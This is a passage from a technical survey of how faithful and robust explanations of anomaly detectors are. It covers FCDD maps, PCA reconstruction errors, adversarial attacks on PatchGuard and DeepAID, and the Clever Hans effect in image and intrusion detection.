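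All these maps are faithful. In (1, 1, 1, 5), the detector took 5 of its 8 points from the fourth cell. Liznerski and colleagues expected that tying the explanation to the score would make FCDD less vulnerable to attack than post-hoc explanations, but left this for later work to test. Their expectation is sound for attacks that separate the explanation from the score, such as those in which Dombrowski and colleagues made the explanation for an image of a dog match that for an image of a cat. But the sum doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the score around the image.

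A sticker in one corner of the photograph can change only the anomaly map cells whose receptive fields include it, so it may not affect the opposite corner of the map. A faint perturbation spread over the whole photograph reaches every cell, and its effect is limited only by how strongly the network responds to small changes.

The guarantee also depends on how the detector pools its map. Many detectors average only the highest cells instead of adding up all the cells. If the score is the value of the highest cell, the maps (6, 5, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 0, 0) give the same score. An attacker could then erase the second cell without changing the alert. Even before an attack, the 5 in that cell did not affect the score, although an analyst would naturally take it as part of the reason for the alert.

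### From cells to pixels

The exact breakdown of the score applies only to the cells, but the analyst usually sees the enlarged map. For example, three neighbouring cells, 8 pixels apart, might have local scores of 4, 0 and 4. If the Gaussian spots have a standard deviation of 12 pixels, one of the widths that Liznerski and colleagues tried, the two outer spots overlap so much that the map is brightest over the middle cell. The brightness is 6.4 there and 5.6 over the outer cells, although the middle cell contributed nothing to the score.

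Blurring the anomaly map with wider spots makes it match the marked defects better. Increasing the width from 4 to 14 pixels raised the localisation AUC on MVTec-AD from 0.857 to 0.922. The detector's decisions were the same at every width because the blur is not used to compute the score.

Large receptive fields also make it harder to trace a cell's score to individual pixels, because the score may come from anywhere in the cell's patch. When Liznerski and colleagues enlarged the receptive field from 53 pixels across to 243, which covers the whole image, the localisation AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.75. In a similar comparison for detection on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell only from 0.933 to 0.924. When the receptive field covers the whole image, a cell in one corner can respond to pixels in the opposite corner, so the cells still add up to the score, but their positions no longer reliably show where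 it came from.

Liznerski and colleagues also rescale the values before displaying them as colours, sometimes relative to the whole dataset and sometimes relative to a single image. With single-image scaling, a large enough decoy can make a real defect look paler even if the defect's local score has not changed. A system that may face attacks should probably let analysts see the original grid on a fixed scale.

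### Errors on features that nobody touched

An autoencoder's error map is also additive, but each feature's reconstruction, and therefore its error, depends on the other features. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, warns that a large error on one feature may therefore come from abnormal behaviour in another. Principal component analysis (PCA), which works like an autoencoder with only linear steps, shows this clearly. For centred data, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Bx$, where the matrix $B$ projects the input onto the directions in which normal data vary most. If feature $j$ changes by $\delta$, the difference $x_i - \hat{x}_i$ for another feature $i$ changes by $-B_{ij}\delta$.

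Suppose a machine has two sensors whose normal readings are always in the ratio 3 to 1. PCA learns this line and reconstructs every input as the closest point on it. The reading (6, 2) lies on the line and has no error. If the first sensor jumps to 9, the closest point to (9, 2) is (8.7, 2.9), so the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.81. The second sensor accounts for 90% of the anomaly score, although its reading did not change.

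Every anomaly this detector can find has the same split, because the error is always perpendicular to the line. The second sensor gets 90% whichever sensor is broken and whatever an attacker does to either. This explanation is exact and perfectly stable, but the analyst can learn nothing about the cause from it.

With more features the errors become more informative, but they can still mislead. Takeishi trained PCA on eleven specifications of 300 cars, then replaced one value in a test car with the highest value in the test set. In one trial, the car's weight was altered but its engine size had the largest error. Across 957 such trials, Shapley values, which SHAP also computes, identified the altered feature more often than the raw errors did. SHAP usually chooses its background values as if the features were independent. A reconstruction detector works only because its features depend on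 each other, so Takeishi instead uses values that are likely given the features that keep their real values. In the two-sensor example with negligible noise, this method would divide the score equally, which is reasonable because we can't tell from two conflicting readings which one is wrong.

The two-step method in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* addresses the same problem. Either approach can bring the explanation closer to the cause, but the analyst must rely on a separate estimate that an attacker can try to manipulate. Raw errors avoid this risk but may point to the wrong feature.

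Image autoencoders have the same difficulty. In a plain autoencoder, all information passes through the narrow middle layer, so a change in one corner of a picture can alter the reconstruction anywhere. An attacker might therefore create errors in a region without touching it. FCDD's receptive fields would prevent this if they are small.

### A faithfulness test on factory recordings

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* tests error maps on sound. It uses 7,562 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, each converted into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. The training recordings are all normal. The 3,235 test recordings include 105 anomalies, in which a board broke, got stuck, or was too thick or uneven.

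The study compares an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one. During training, the masked autoencoder receives spectrograms with small squares covering 30% of their area and learns to fill in the hidden parts from their surroundings. At test time it receives the whole recording, and its score is still the reconstruction error.

The study's faithfulness test is the substitution described earlier, in which reconstructions replace the highlighted parts of a recording. If $e_1$ is the error of the original recording and $e_2$ the error of the modified one, the faithfulness score is

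$$FF = \max\left(1 - \frac{e_2}{e_1},\, 0\right).$$

A score near 1 means that replacing the highlighted parts removed almost all of the error.

The masked autoencoder's explanations were more faithful than the ordinary one's with all six explanation methods, and its error map did best when only the few most anomalous moments were highlighted. Its explanations also agreed better with intervals that experts had marked in 46 of the anomalous recordings. The best F-score, which accounts for both missed and false intervals, was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder and 0.55 for the ordinary one. The masked autoencoder's average detection AUC over five training runs was slightly lower (0.864 versus 0.885), but the results varied between runs by more than that.

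The test favors error maps over gradient methods because it replaces the values where the error is largest with ones chosen to match the reconstruction. Comparing the two autoencoders is more informative. In the two-sensor detector, replacing the second reading in (9, 2) with its reconstruction gives a faithfulness score of 0.99, while replacing the first, which caused the anomaly, gives only 0.19. The test correctly locates the error, but an explanation that identified the cause would fail it. One version of the study's test also partly measures correctness as well as faithfulness, because it replaces only segments that overlap with the experts' marks.

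The study did not attack either autoencoder. The masked one learns to rely on context, so an attacker might be able to shift its errors by altering the sounds around an anomaly, but this is only a guess.

### PatchGuard and attacks on the map

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked anomaly maps directly in *PatchGuard*. The attacker tries to raise the anomaly score at every normal pixel and lower it at every defective one, and may change each image pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker has white-box access to the detector and knows where the defect is, which is plausible for someone who made the defect. The detectors in the comparison include PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with stored normal patches, and GLASS, which trains on synthetic anomalies. The table gives AUCs in percent, averaged over eight datasets of industrial and medical images.

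| Detector | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Localisation, clean | Localisation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.0 | 4.2 | 95.7 | 4.3 |
| DRAEM | 86.7 | 4.6 | 91.0 | 5.6 |
| GeneralAD | 95.5 | 12.6 | 97.0 | 12.6 |
| GLAD | 97.2 | 10.8 | 97.2 | 13.6 |
| GLASS | 98.1 | 7.4 | 97.2 | 7.1 |
| PatchGuard | 89.3 | 74.1 | 94.8 | 81.1 |

An AUC of 4.3 is far worse than guessing. A normal pixel scores higher than a defective one about 96% of the time, so the attacked map is close to a negative of the correct one. An analyst who knew about the attack could find the defect by looking for the lowest values.

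PatchGuard, the detector that Nafez and colleagues built to withstand such attacks, trains on normal images and artificial defects. It makes each defect by estimating where the object is in a normal image and distorting a rotated rectangle there, so the exact location of the anomalous pixels is known. A vision transformer divides each image into 256 patches and scores each one. Training compares every patch's score with its label, whereas FCDD's confetti training checks only the total score.

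In adversarial training, an attack searches for the perturbation of each image that most increases the loss, and the network learns from both the original and attacked images. Another term in the loss encourages each patch to attend to many others, because Nafez and colleagues found that images with more widely spread attention were harder to attack.

Most of PatchGuard's robustness comes from adversarial training. Without it, localisation AUC on MVTec-AD was 97.4 on clean images and 12.5 under attack, compared with 92.7 and 73.8 for the full method. Removing only the attention term reduced the AUC under attack to 65.3. Architecture also matters, as replacing the transformer with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reduced it to 28.3. Adversarial training was much less effective for the earlier detectors. GLASS reached only 21.2 under attack on the same images, and PatchCore, with an adversarially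 trained feature extractor, reached 10.3.

PatchGuard's detection figures are less convincing. Its anomaly score is the average of the five highest patch scores, and Nafez and colleagues argue that the best attack on the map is therefore also the best attack on the anomaly score. This is true for a normal image, where both attacks raise the patch scores. But evading detection on an anomalous image requires lowering the highest patch scores, while the attack on the map raises the scores of all the normal patches. If that attack succeeds, the image may still trigger an alert, but with the wrong patches highlighted.

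The results for individual products suggest that this happened. Under attack, the detection AUC rose from 71.8 to 79.6 for capsules and from 55.4 to 56.6 for screws. An attacker could have done better by leaving those images alone, so this cannot have been the strongest attack on detection, and the average of 74.1 is probably too high. Nafez and colleagues also describe an attack that lowers the anomaly scores of defective patches and leaves those of normal patches unchanged, and they report that PatchGuard is robust to it. The localisation figures are more reliable, because the attack aimed directly at the patches, and localisation got worse for all fifteen products.

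Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested the same kind of attack on a detector that needs only four normal images. It takes patch features from a large pretrained network and scores each patch by its distance to the closest patch in those images. With $a_j$ for the score of patch $j$, and $I_0$ and $I_1$ for the normal and defective patches, the attacker maximises

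$$\frac{1}{|I_0|}\sum_{j \in I_0} a_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{j \in I_1} a_j.$$

This attack also reversed the ranking. The defence computes maps for several slightly shifted copies of the image and takes the median at each position. Shifting partly weakens the perturbation because it no longer lines up with the network's patches. A small additional network tries to undo what remains. Together, these raised the image-level AUC under attack by about 27%, and a measure of the map's overlap with each defect by about 51%. The detector computes its score from the repaired map, so the explanation still matches the decision, which would not be the case if only the explanation were smoothed.

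### Does localisation accuracy measure faithfulness?

A localisation AUC compares the map with defect outlines drawn by people, so it measures correctness rather than faithfulness. Changing the width of the spots in FCDD's blur moved the AUC by more than six points without affecting any decision. PatchGuard had a localisation AUC of 93.8 on clean images of screws but could barely tell defective screws from good ones. A map can rank most defective pixels above most normal ones even if the five highest patches, which decide the alert, score no higher in defective screws than in good ones.

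PatchGuard's map is just as faithful without adversarial training as with it, because both versions compute their scores from their maps in the same way. Adversarial training made the map more accurate under attack. For detectors like these, a low localisation AUC under attack mainly shows that the detector itself has given high local scores to the wrong places.

As with faithfulness, separate averages for detection and localisation do not show how many attacked anomalies still raise an alert and also have their highest-scoring patches on the defect.

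The replacement test from the acoustic study could also show how much of an attacked score depends on the highlighted region, but it could mislead when the map is pooled. If PatchGuard's five highest patches are replaced with normal ones, the next five take their place in the score. If the attack has raised the scores of many normal patches, the overall score might hardly fall, and the map would look unfaithful even though it contained exactly the values the detector used. Replacing more and more patches and recording when the alert ends would avoid this mistake.

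## What have tests on security anomaly detectors found?

Results from image detectors may not carry over to network security detectors. An attacker can slightly adjust every pixel of a photograph, but an intruder controls only some of the packets on a network, and the statistics that a detector computes from those packets change together. Han and colleagues ran the most direct test on a security detector, attacking DeepAID's explanations of alerts from Kitsune, a one-class detector. The other tests described here used supervised classifiers, and several did not search for harmful perturbations.

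### How DeepAID finds a normal reference

DeepAID compares each anomaly with a constructed normal reference, and its search for that reference starts at the anomaly $x$ itself. In each round, DeepAID uses gradient descent to reduce

$$D(x^*; x) = \max\bigl(0,\; s(x^*) - (\tau - \epsilon)\bigr) + \lambda\,\|x^* - x\|_2.$$

The first term is positive until the reference's score falls a small margin $\epsilon$ below the threshold. After that, only the second term matters, and it pulls the reference back towards the anomaly. The reference therefore tends to end up just inside the normal region and may not look like typical traffic.

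After each descent, DeepAID multiplies every feature's gradient by the feature's value, keeps the change to the feature with the largest product, and resets the others to their values in the anomaly. By default it runs 20 rounds. It then adds up each feature's importance over the rounds and shows the analyst the top $K$ features.

One explained alert came from a device that was scanning its local network while infected with Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. According to the explanation, the device had sent about 100,000 packets in five seconds, compared with 10,000 in the reference. The packets were also almost identical in size, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 10. An operator could recognise a scan from these differences.

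Other explanations revealed a fault in Kitsune. Some false alarms had covariance features with values around $10^{28}$, which Han and colleagues traced to an approximation in Kitsune's code. Computing the features exactly reduced the false alarms from 1,556 to 79 and lost only 0.17% of the detections. This is good evidence that the detector had relied on the features in the explanation, although simply ranking the reconstruction errors would probably have found such extreme values too.

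In a more systematic test of faithfulness, DeepAID explained 10,000 anomalies detected by Kitsune, which had been trained on the first 50,000 normal records of the Mirai dataset. Setting the ten features DeepAID chose for each anomaly to their reference values ended about 91.5% of the alerts, a measure called the label flipping rate.

The rate favors DeepAID because its search is designed to end the alert. The comparison with other explainers was also uneven, since LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT explained a supervised stand-in for Kitsune, trained on 5,000 normal and 5,000 anomalous records. They may have described the stand-in accurately and still scored badly on Kitsune. DeepAID's own figure does not depend on this comparison. It shows that the explanations were usually faithful in the sense that the listed changes would have ended the alert, but only for anomalies that had not been adversarially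 perturbed.

### The attacks on DeepAID

The attacker in the main test looks for a small change to the anomaly that greatly changes the reference DeepAID finds. Han and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \|D(\tilde{x};\tilde{x}) - D(x;x)\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_p < \delta.$$

Computing how a change to the input affects all 20 rounds is difficult, so the attacker pretends that DeepAID takes a single gradient step and stops. With step size $\alpha$, the explanation is then about $\alpha\nabla D(x;x)$, and the attacker maximises

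$$\|\alpha\nabla D(\tilde{x};\tilde{x}) - \alpha\nabla D(x;x)\|_2.$$

They ran this attack alongside three simpler tests, and compared the lists of important features before and after each perturbation by their Jaccard overlap.

| Perturbation | Choice and size | Explainers tested | Result for DeepAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all features | Random, standard deviation 0.01 | All | Highest overlap |
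| Optimised change | Moves the gradient as far as possible, total length below 0.2 | DeepAID only | Overlap above 0.91 |
| Noise on irrelevant features | Random, standard deviation 0.01, half of the features | All | Little change |
| One irrelevant feature altered | Random feature, set to 0.8 times the anomaly's largest value | All | Higher overlap than the other explainers |

"Irrelevant" features here are those not in the original explanation. All features are scaled between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length 0.2 could change one feature by a fifth of its range, or all 115 by about 2% each. The overlap fell linearly as perturbations grew.

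Adding random noise to the anomaly before DeepAID's first search round reduced the attack's effect further. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 or more removed most of the effect. At 0.02 on each of 115 features, the noise moves the starting point by a total distance of about 0.21, which is about as far as the attack moves it. The noise also changes some explanations when there is no attack, but at a standard deviation of 0.04 the overlap with the noise-free explanation was still above 0.95.

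Han and colleagues call the two tests with irrelevant features distance-based attacks because they are designed to distort the two distance terms in DeepAID's original objective. One makes small changes to many features to distort the count of differing features, and the other makes one large change to distort the Euclidean distance. Han and colleagues attribute DeepAID's resistance to multiplying gradients by feature values, which gives little weight to small changes, and to updating only a few features per round.

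Both tests choose their perturbations at random, so neither searches for the worst case. The test with one large change also excludes the altered feature when measuring overlap. This makes sense for checking whether the rest of the explanation stays the same, but an attacker might want the altered feature to top the list as a decoy, and the test would not count that as a successful attack. The decoy might even be a faithful part of the explanation, if the detector does score the new value as abnormal.

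### Why the main attack is a weak test

The search starts with the reference equal to the anomaly, so the distance between them is zero. $D(x;x)$ is then the amount by which the score exceeds $\tau - \epsilon$, and its gradient is the gradient of the score. The attack therefore targets an ordinary gradient explanation of Kitsune, much like the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues on image classifiers. The overlap of 0.91 measures how well a perturbation designed for that explanation transfers to DeepAID.

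Han and colleagues provide some evidence that it transfers poorly. For one anomaly, they perturbed the two most important features by different amounts and found that the attacker's objective differed widely from the real effect on the reference. When DeepAID ran only three or five rounds, the feature list still changed in small regions, but with 20 rounds the attack had no effect. They interpret this as natural robustness. The result does suggest that repeated rounds smooth out perturbations to these two features, but it also means the attacker was following the wrong objective.

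The attack does not have to preserve the alert either. If a perturbation lowers the score below $\tau - \epsilon$, the gradient of the first term becomes zero, and the simplified objective counts the loss of the whole gradient as a change in the explanation. An analyst would see no explanation for a record that no longer raises an alert. Han and colleagues do not report how many attacked records still raised one.

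An average overlap of 0.91 could describe very different outcomes. If each list has ten features, half of the lists could have had one feature replaced while the rest stayed the same, or 9% of the lists could have changed completely. An intruder who can choose which malicious traffic to send would care about those 9%, so a test should also report the worst cases.

The other explainers were tested against the noise and the distance-based attacks but not the optimised one, so the results can't show that DeepAID withstands an optimised attack better than DeepLIFT or LIME. A fair comparison would need a separate optimised attack for each method, because a perturbation designed for one may have little effect on another.

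The overlap also ignores the reference values, so an attacked explanation could list the same ten features with values that no longer end the alert and still have an overlap of 1. Recomputing the label flipping rate on the attacked anomalies would catch this failure and require only one run of the detector per explanation. Reporting that rate together with the share of attacked anomalies that still raise an alert would come much closer to measuring whether DeepAID's explanations stay faithful.

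### Robustness from missing gradients

Han and colleagues argue that DeepAID is naturally robust because an attacker cannot compute the gradient of the whole search. The resets and the choice of the most important feature make the explanation change in jumps. But an explanation can be easy to change even if its gradient doesn't help the attacker.

The earlier detector, which sums three squared deviations and has a threshold of 9, gives an anomaly with deviations (2.3, 2.2, 0) a score of 10.13. The smallest single-feature change that ends the alert is reducing the first deviation to about 2.04, so an explanation limited to one feature would name the first. An input with deviations (2.2, 2.3, 0) gets the same score, but its explanation would name the second feature.

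The named feature changes only where the first two deviations are equal. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find a perturbation that changes it. Yet about a quarter of all perturbations of length 0.15 switch the named feature, and none of them ends the alert. An attacker who tried ten at random would have a 95% chance of finding one that switches the feature.

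Both explanations in this example are faithful, since each proposes a change that would end the alert, but their overlap is zero. Low overlap can simply mean that an anomaly has several good references and DeepAID has to pick one.

Random guessing would work much less well with 115 features. But an evaluator could search without an exact gradient of the original procedure, either by simulating all 20 rounds with a smooth approximation of the resets or by using only the explanations that DeepAID returns. If the overlap stayed above 0.9 against several such searches, that would be much stronger evidence than one failed approximation.

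The noisy start needs a similar test. The attacker in the experiment computed the perturbation from the original anomaly and ignored the noise that DeepAID would add. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that changes the explanation on average over many noisy starts. This might be harder, but the experiment does not show by how much.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks may succeed. An attacker could poison the detector's training data, hijack the search so that it finds a false reference, or spread an anomaly over so many features that no short explanation is possible. In the last case, for example, if all 115 features deviate by 0.3, the squared deviations add up to 10.35. Returning ten features to normal lowers the sum only to 9.45, which still exceeds a threshold of 9, so even a perfect search could not find a ten-feature explanation that ends the alert.

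Han and colleagues did not attack DeepAID's explanations of DeepLog, a one-class detector for system logs. DeepLog learns to predict the next log entry from normal sequences and flags entries to which it gave a low probability. Han and colleagues know of no attacks on explanations of this kind and expect them to be more robust because log entries are discrete. Discrete entries rule out very small perturbations, but they don't limit how much replacing one entry can change the explanation.

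DeepAID's procedure for DeepLog also uses a hard threshold. It attributes the anomaly to the last entry if changing the earlier entries seems unlikely to help and the detector gives some other last entry a probability above 0.3. Otherwise, it searches the earlier entries for the cause. If replacing one entry moved that probability from 0.29 to 0.31, the explanation could point to a different part of the log.

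### Tests on supervised security classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues studied six explanation methods on four supervised systems that detect malicious Android apps or PDF files, or find vulnerabilities in source code. They included robustness among their criteria but judged it from earlier research, including work by Dombrowski and colleagues.

Overall, they found integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation the most suitable methods for security. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated both methods, among others, on image classifiers. The recommendation also reflects criteria such as accuracy and speed, so it does not show that these explanations withstand attacks.

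*Beyond Detection Accuracy* applied its protocol of small random perturbations to three supervised tree models for traffic from connected devices: a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds many trees one after another. It used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, to explain the 100 records. The study kept up to five perturbations per record, each of which preserved the class and changed the model's confidence by at most 0.05.

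Four measures describe the result: top-five overlap, rank correlation, cosine similarity (which compares the direction of the whole attribution vector), and drift (the relative change in the size of the attributions). The table gives averages, with separate figures for attacks and benign traffic for the last two.

| Model | Top-five overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity, attacks / benign | Drift, attacks / benign |
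|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.05 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.24 / 0.13 |

For XGBoost, the median overlap was 0.67, which means that a typical perturbation replaced one of the top five features. These perturbations were small and not adversarial, so an attack on this model that replaced one feature in five would be no more effective than the noise. Doubling the noise lowered the average overlap from 0.78 to 0.75.

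Explanations of attacks drifted more than those of benign traffic in all three models. This matters because analysts mostly read explanations of suspected attacks. The same difference might appear in a one-class detector, whose explanations concern inputs far from its training data. But these classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, so the results can't establish whether it would.

The study also shows how an attacker might make explanations unavailable without changing them. Warnecke and colleagues warn of inputs that make explanations slower to compute. On the test computer, TreeSHAP produced about 3,400 explanations per second for XGBoost but only seven for the random forest. An intruder who set off many alerts could easily create a backlog of explanations for the random forest.

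Sen, Glomb and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured the largest change in SHAP explanations when every feature could move by up to 1% of its range. Their benchmark is for smart grids, which are power networks with digital controls. Despite the title, the models in their case study were supervised. They compared explaining an ensemble of logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network as a single black box with combining separate explanations of its parts.

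The combined explanations were less sensitive on average, by a fairly small 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The advantage appeared mainly on two datasets, and the combined explanations were slightly less accurate and took longer to compute. Taking the largest change suits a test against attackers, but Sen and colleagues do not describe an optimised search for it. They discuss the result as sensitivity to noise, which is probably the safer interpretation. They also define resistance to evasion as the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision, but report no results for it.

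*Beyond Detection Accuracy* reports that Munilla and Khammas tested SHAP and LIME on two kinds of intrusion classifier, neural networks and a random forest, under DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that alters the decision. Because evasion attacks aim to change the decision, a changed explanation may still be faithful. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* also mentions E-XAI, which compares SHAP and LIME on three network datasets and includes robustness among its six criteria.

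### Perturbations that real traffic cannot produce

All of these experiments change features directly rather than the traffic an intruder would change. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that a real record must satisfy. For example, the mean packet size must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and TCP-specific features must be zero for other protocols. Many explainers query the model on records that break such rules.

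An explanation can depend on behaviour that never matters in practice if the explainer queries impossible records. Suppose two classifiers agree on every possible record but differ on impossible ones. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explainer that queries only valid records must explain both classifiers the same way, but one that also queries impossible records may explain them differently. The same reasoning applies to Kitsune, because DeepAID keeps each feature within its range but does not check whether the feature values can occur together, so its search may pass through impossible records.

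In six of twelve settings with supervised classifiers, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run. In those six, a version that samples realistic records and repairs broken rules had an average overlap of 0.575 between runs. The faithfulness measure, a correlation between the attributions and the effect of replacing features with their averages, changed sign between the two versions in five of the twelve settings. Because the new version changes both the sampling and the repairs, it isn't clear which caused the difference. Even so, perfect repeatability can evidently depend on the choice of artificial inputs.

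El-Mahmoud and colleagues also attacked a supervised neural network with two standard evasion methods, then repaired the perturbed records to satisfy the rules. With changes of up to 10% of each feature's range, the repair lowered the success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% for one attack and from 74.6% to 58.8% for the other. These reductions probably overstate the protection, because the attacker did not know about the repair. An adaptive attacker would search among valid records from the start, and the researchers left testing such an attacker to future work.

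They compared the explanations before and after one of the attacks. A rule-aware version of DeepLIFT had the highest cosine similarity, averaging 0.452 across attack sizes, followed by a similar version of integrated gradients at 0.413. But the rule-aware versions of LIME and SHAP did worse than the standard ones, so respecting the rules did not consistently make explanations more stable. The two best methods also used a real training record near the decision threshold as their baseline instead of a record of zeros, which may explain part of their advantage.

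The adversarial perturbations in this test targeted the prediction. If the averages include the many records whose predicted class changed, some of the low similarity would be expected even from faithful explanations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers who keep the alert and change only its explanation.

For Kitsune, a realistic test would change packets, recompute all 115 statistics and then compare the explanations. Many of the perturbations that Han and colleagues allowed may then be impossible, because the statistics for different time windows share packets. But the limit of 0.2 would no longer apply, because an intruder can send extra traffic that changes some statistics far more than that, as long as the intrusion still works and the alert remains. DeepAID's explanations could therefore be more or less stable than the overlap of 0.91 suggests.

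## What do defenders and attackers learn from explanations?

Han and colleagues used DeepAID's explanations to find a fault in Kitsune's code. Defenders can learn about a detector this way, and a sudden change in its explanations might also alert them to tampered input. Attackers who can see the explanations can learn from them too.

### Right for the wrong reasons

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for cases where anomaly detectors raise correct alerts based on the wrong parts of an image. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to the gestures of the people around him. The researchers tested a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector on images from MVTec-AD and from MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of artificial corruption.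 All three detectors modelled normal images, though the researchers tuned the deep one on a validation set that included some anomalies.

In both datasets the location of each anomaly is known. Kauffmann and colleagues explained the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation and measured the cosine similarity between each heatmap and the true anomalous region. They then defined

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection AUC} - \text{cosine similarity}.$$

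A score near 100 percent means that the detector finds almost all anomalies but the heatmap misses them. The table shows the industrial product with the highest score for each detector. The cosine similarities can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Detector | Product | Detection AUC | Cosine similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
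| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |

One picture showed a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details around the edge. Kauffmann and colleagues call this kind of mismatch widespread, and every detector showed it on some classes. They scored whole classes rather than single alerts, so it is unknown how often a correct alert was based on the wrong features.

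They blame the design of the detectors more than the training data, unlike FCDD's reliance on a watermark, which came from the photographs. In images with many pixels, the distances to all the training images become similar, and the score of a kernel density estimator reduces to roughly

$$s(x) \approx \|x - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. Any departure from the average then counts, including wood grain that runs differently in every plank. An autoencoder may rebuild a contamination more easily than some normal details, which then dominate the error. A deep detector's network may compress exactly those features in which an anomaly would show.

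Kauffmann and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by bagging, which here meant putting the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaging them. The combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep one, but part of that improvement came from its lower AUC, because the Clever Hans score is calculated from the AUC. The combined heatmaps overlapped with the true anomalies more often but were still far from matching them. The researchers expected the combination to generalise better but did not test it under new conditions.

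### When an odd explanation is accurate

A high Clever Hans score doesn't always mean that the detector used the wrong evidence. If a heatmap marks a quarter of the anomalous pixels evenly and nothing else, its cosine similarity is 0.5. With perfect detection, the Clever Hans score would be 50, even though all the evidence came from the anomaly. The deep detector scored 59.7 on digits with added stripes, where it responded mostly to the edges of the stripes, which seem a reasonable way to recognise a stripe.

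A heatmap of the whole score can also mislead when normal inputs share most of that score. Suppose a detector adds up squared deviations from the average plank. On a defective plank, 900 pixels of grain and 100 pixels of defect each contribute 1, so the score is 1,000. The cosine similarity between the heatmap and the defect mask is 0.32, about the same as for the real wood detector. A good plank with the same amount of grain scores 900. If the threshold is 950, the detector correctly flags only the defective plank, and it does so because of the defect. The heatmap is faithful to the score even though it mostly shows grain, which makes up 90% of the total.

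An analyst could check this by looking at heatmaps of good planks or by changing the grain. Ruff and colleagues blurred the grain, and detection got worse. The real detector therefore probably did use the grain to tell planks apart, although blurring may also have hidden some fine defects.

The best reason to believe an odd explanation is that a prediction it leads to about the detector comes true. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example with D2Neighbors, a detector that scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared distances to the training images. D2Neighbors worked surprisingly well on five MVTec-AD products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background.

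To find out why, they divided the score by spatial frequency as well as by pixel. Let $v_k$ be a set of standard patterns that range from smooth shading to fine stripes. For a training image $u_j$,

$$\|x-u_j\|^2 = \sum_k \bigl(v_k^\top (x-u_j)\bigr)^2,$$

so each frequency has an exact share of the distance. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, which carry the finest detail.

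If the detector depends on such detail, removing it should lower the scores. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to shrinking the photographs with a method that smooths neighbouring pixels. D2Neighbors then missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%, although the image quality had improved. They repaired the detector by adding a blur at its input. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

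| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

This is much stronger evidence than a mismatch between a heatmap and the outline of a defect, because the explanation helped the researchers anticipate a failure and repair it. A new threshold might also have solved part of the problem, since the scores of all the images fell. The change in resizing was not malicious, so the experiment does not measure how the detectors or their explanations respond to an attack.

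The same study found a comparable flaw in a classifier that used features from a pretrained network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations of the features showed that the network treated positive X-rays as similar because of text printed on them. On the more varied of two image sources, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays without COVID-19. Here too, Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data. The network had learned by matching images with captions, and printed text helps with that task.

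A simpler model can provide another check. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a supervised classifier to recognise traffic from infected computers. According to SHAP, the classifier relied heavily on the time at which a connection started. That can't help with future traffic, because the dates in the training data won't recur. A nine-node decision tree, small enough to read in full, also used the start time and was almost as accurate (83.6% versus 86.4%). This agreement doesn't prove that SHAP described the larger model correctly, but it shows that the shortcut was available in the data.

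### Features that are neither robust nor useful

Blurring away the suspicious detail improved detection in Kauffmann and colleagues' experiment but worsened it in the wood experiment. An explanation can show that a detector relies on an odd feature without showing whether the detector would do better without it.

Lau and colleagues studied a related question with their drone detectors, treating the output of a neuron just before the final layer as a feature $f$. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy this correlation with an allowed perturbation. Earlier work on classifiers found that non-robust features often predict the class well, which would explain why networks learn them.

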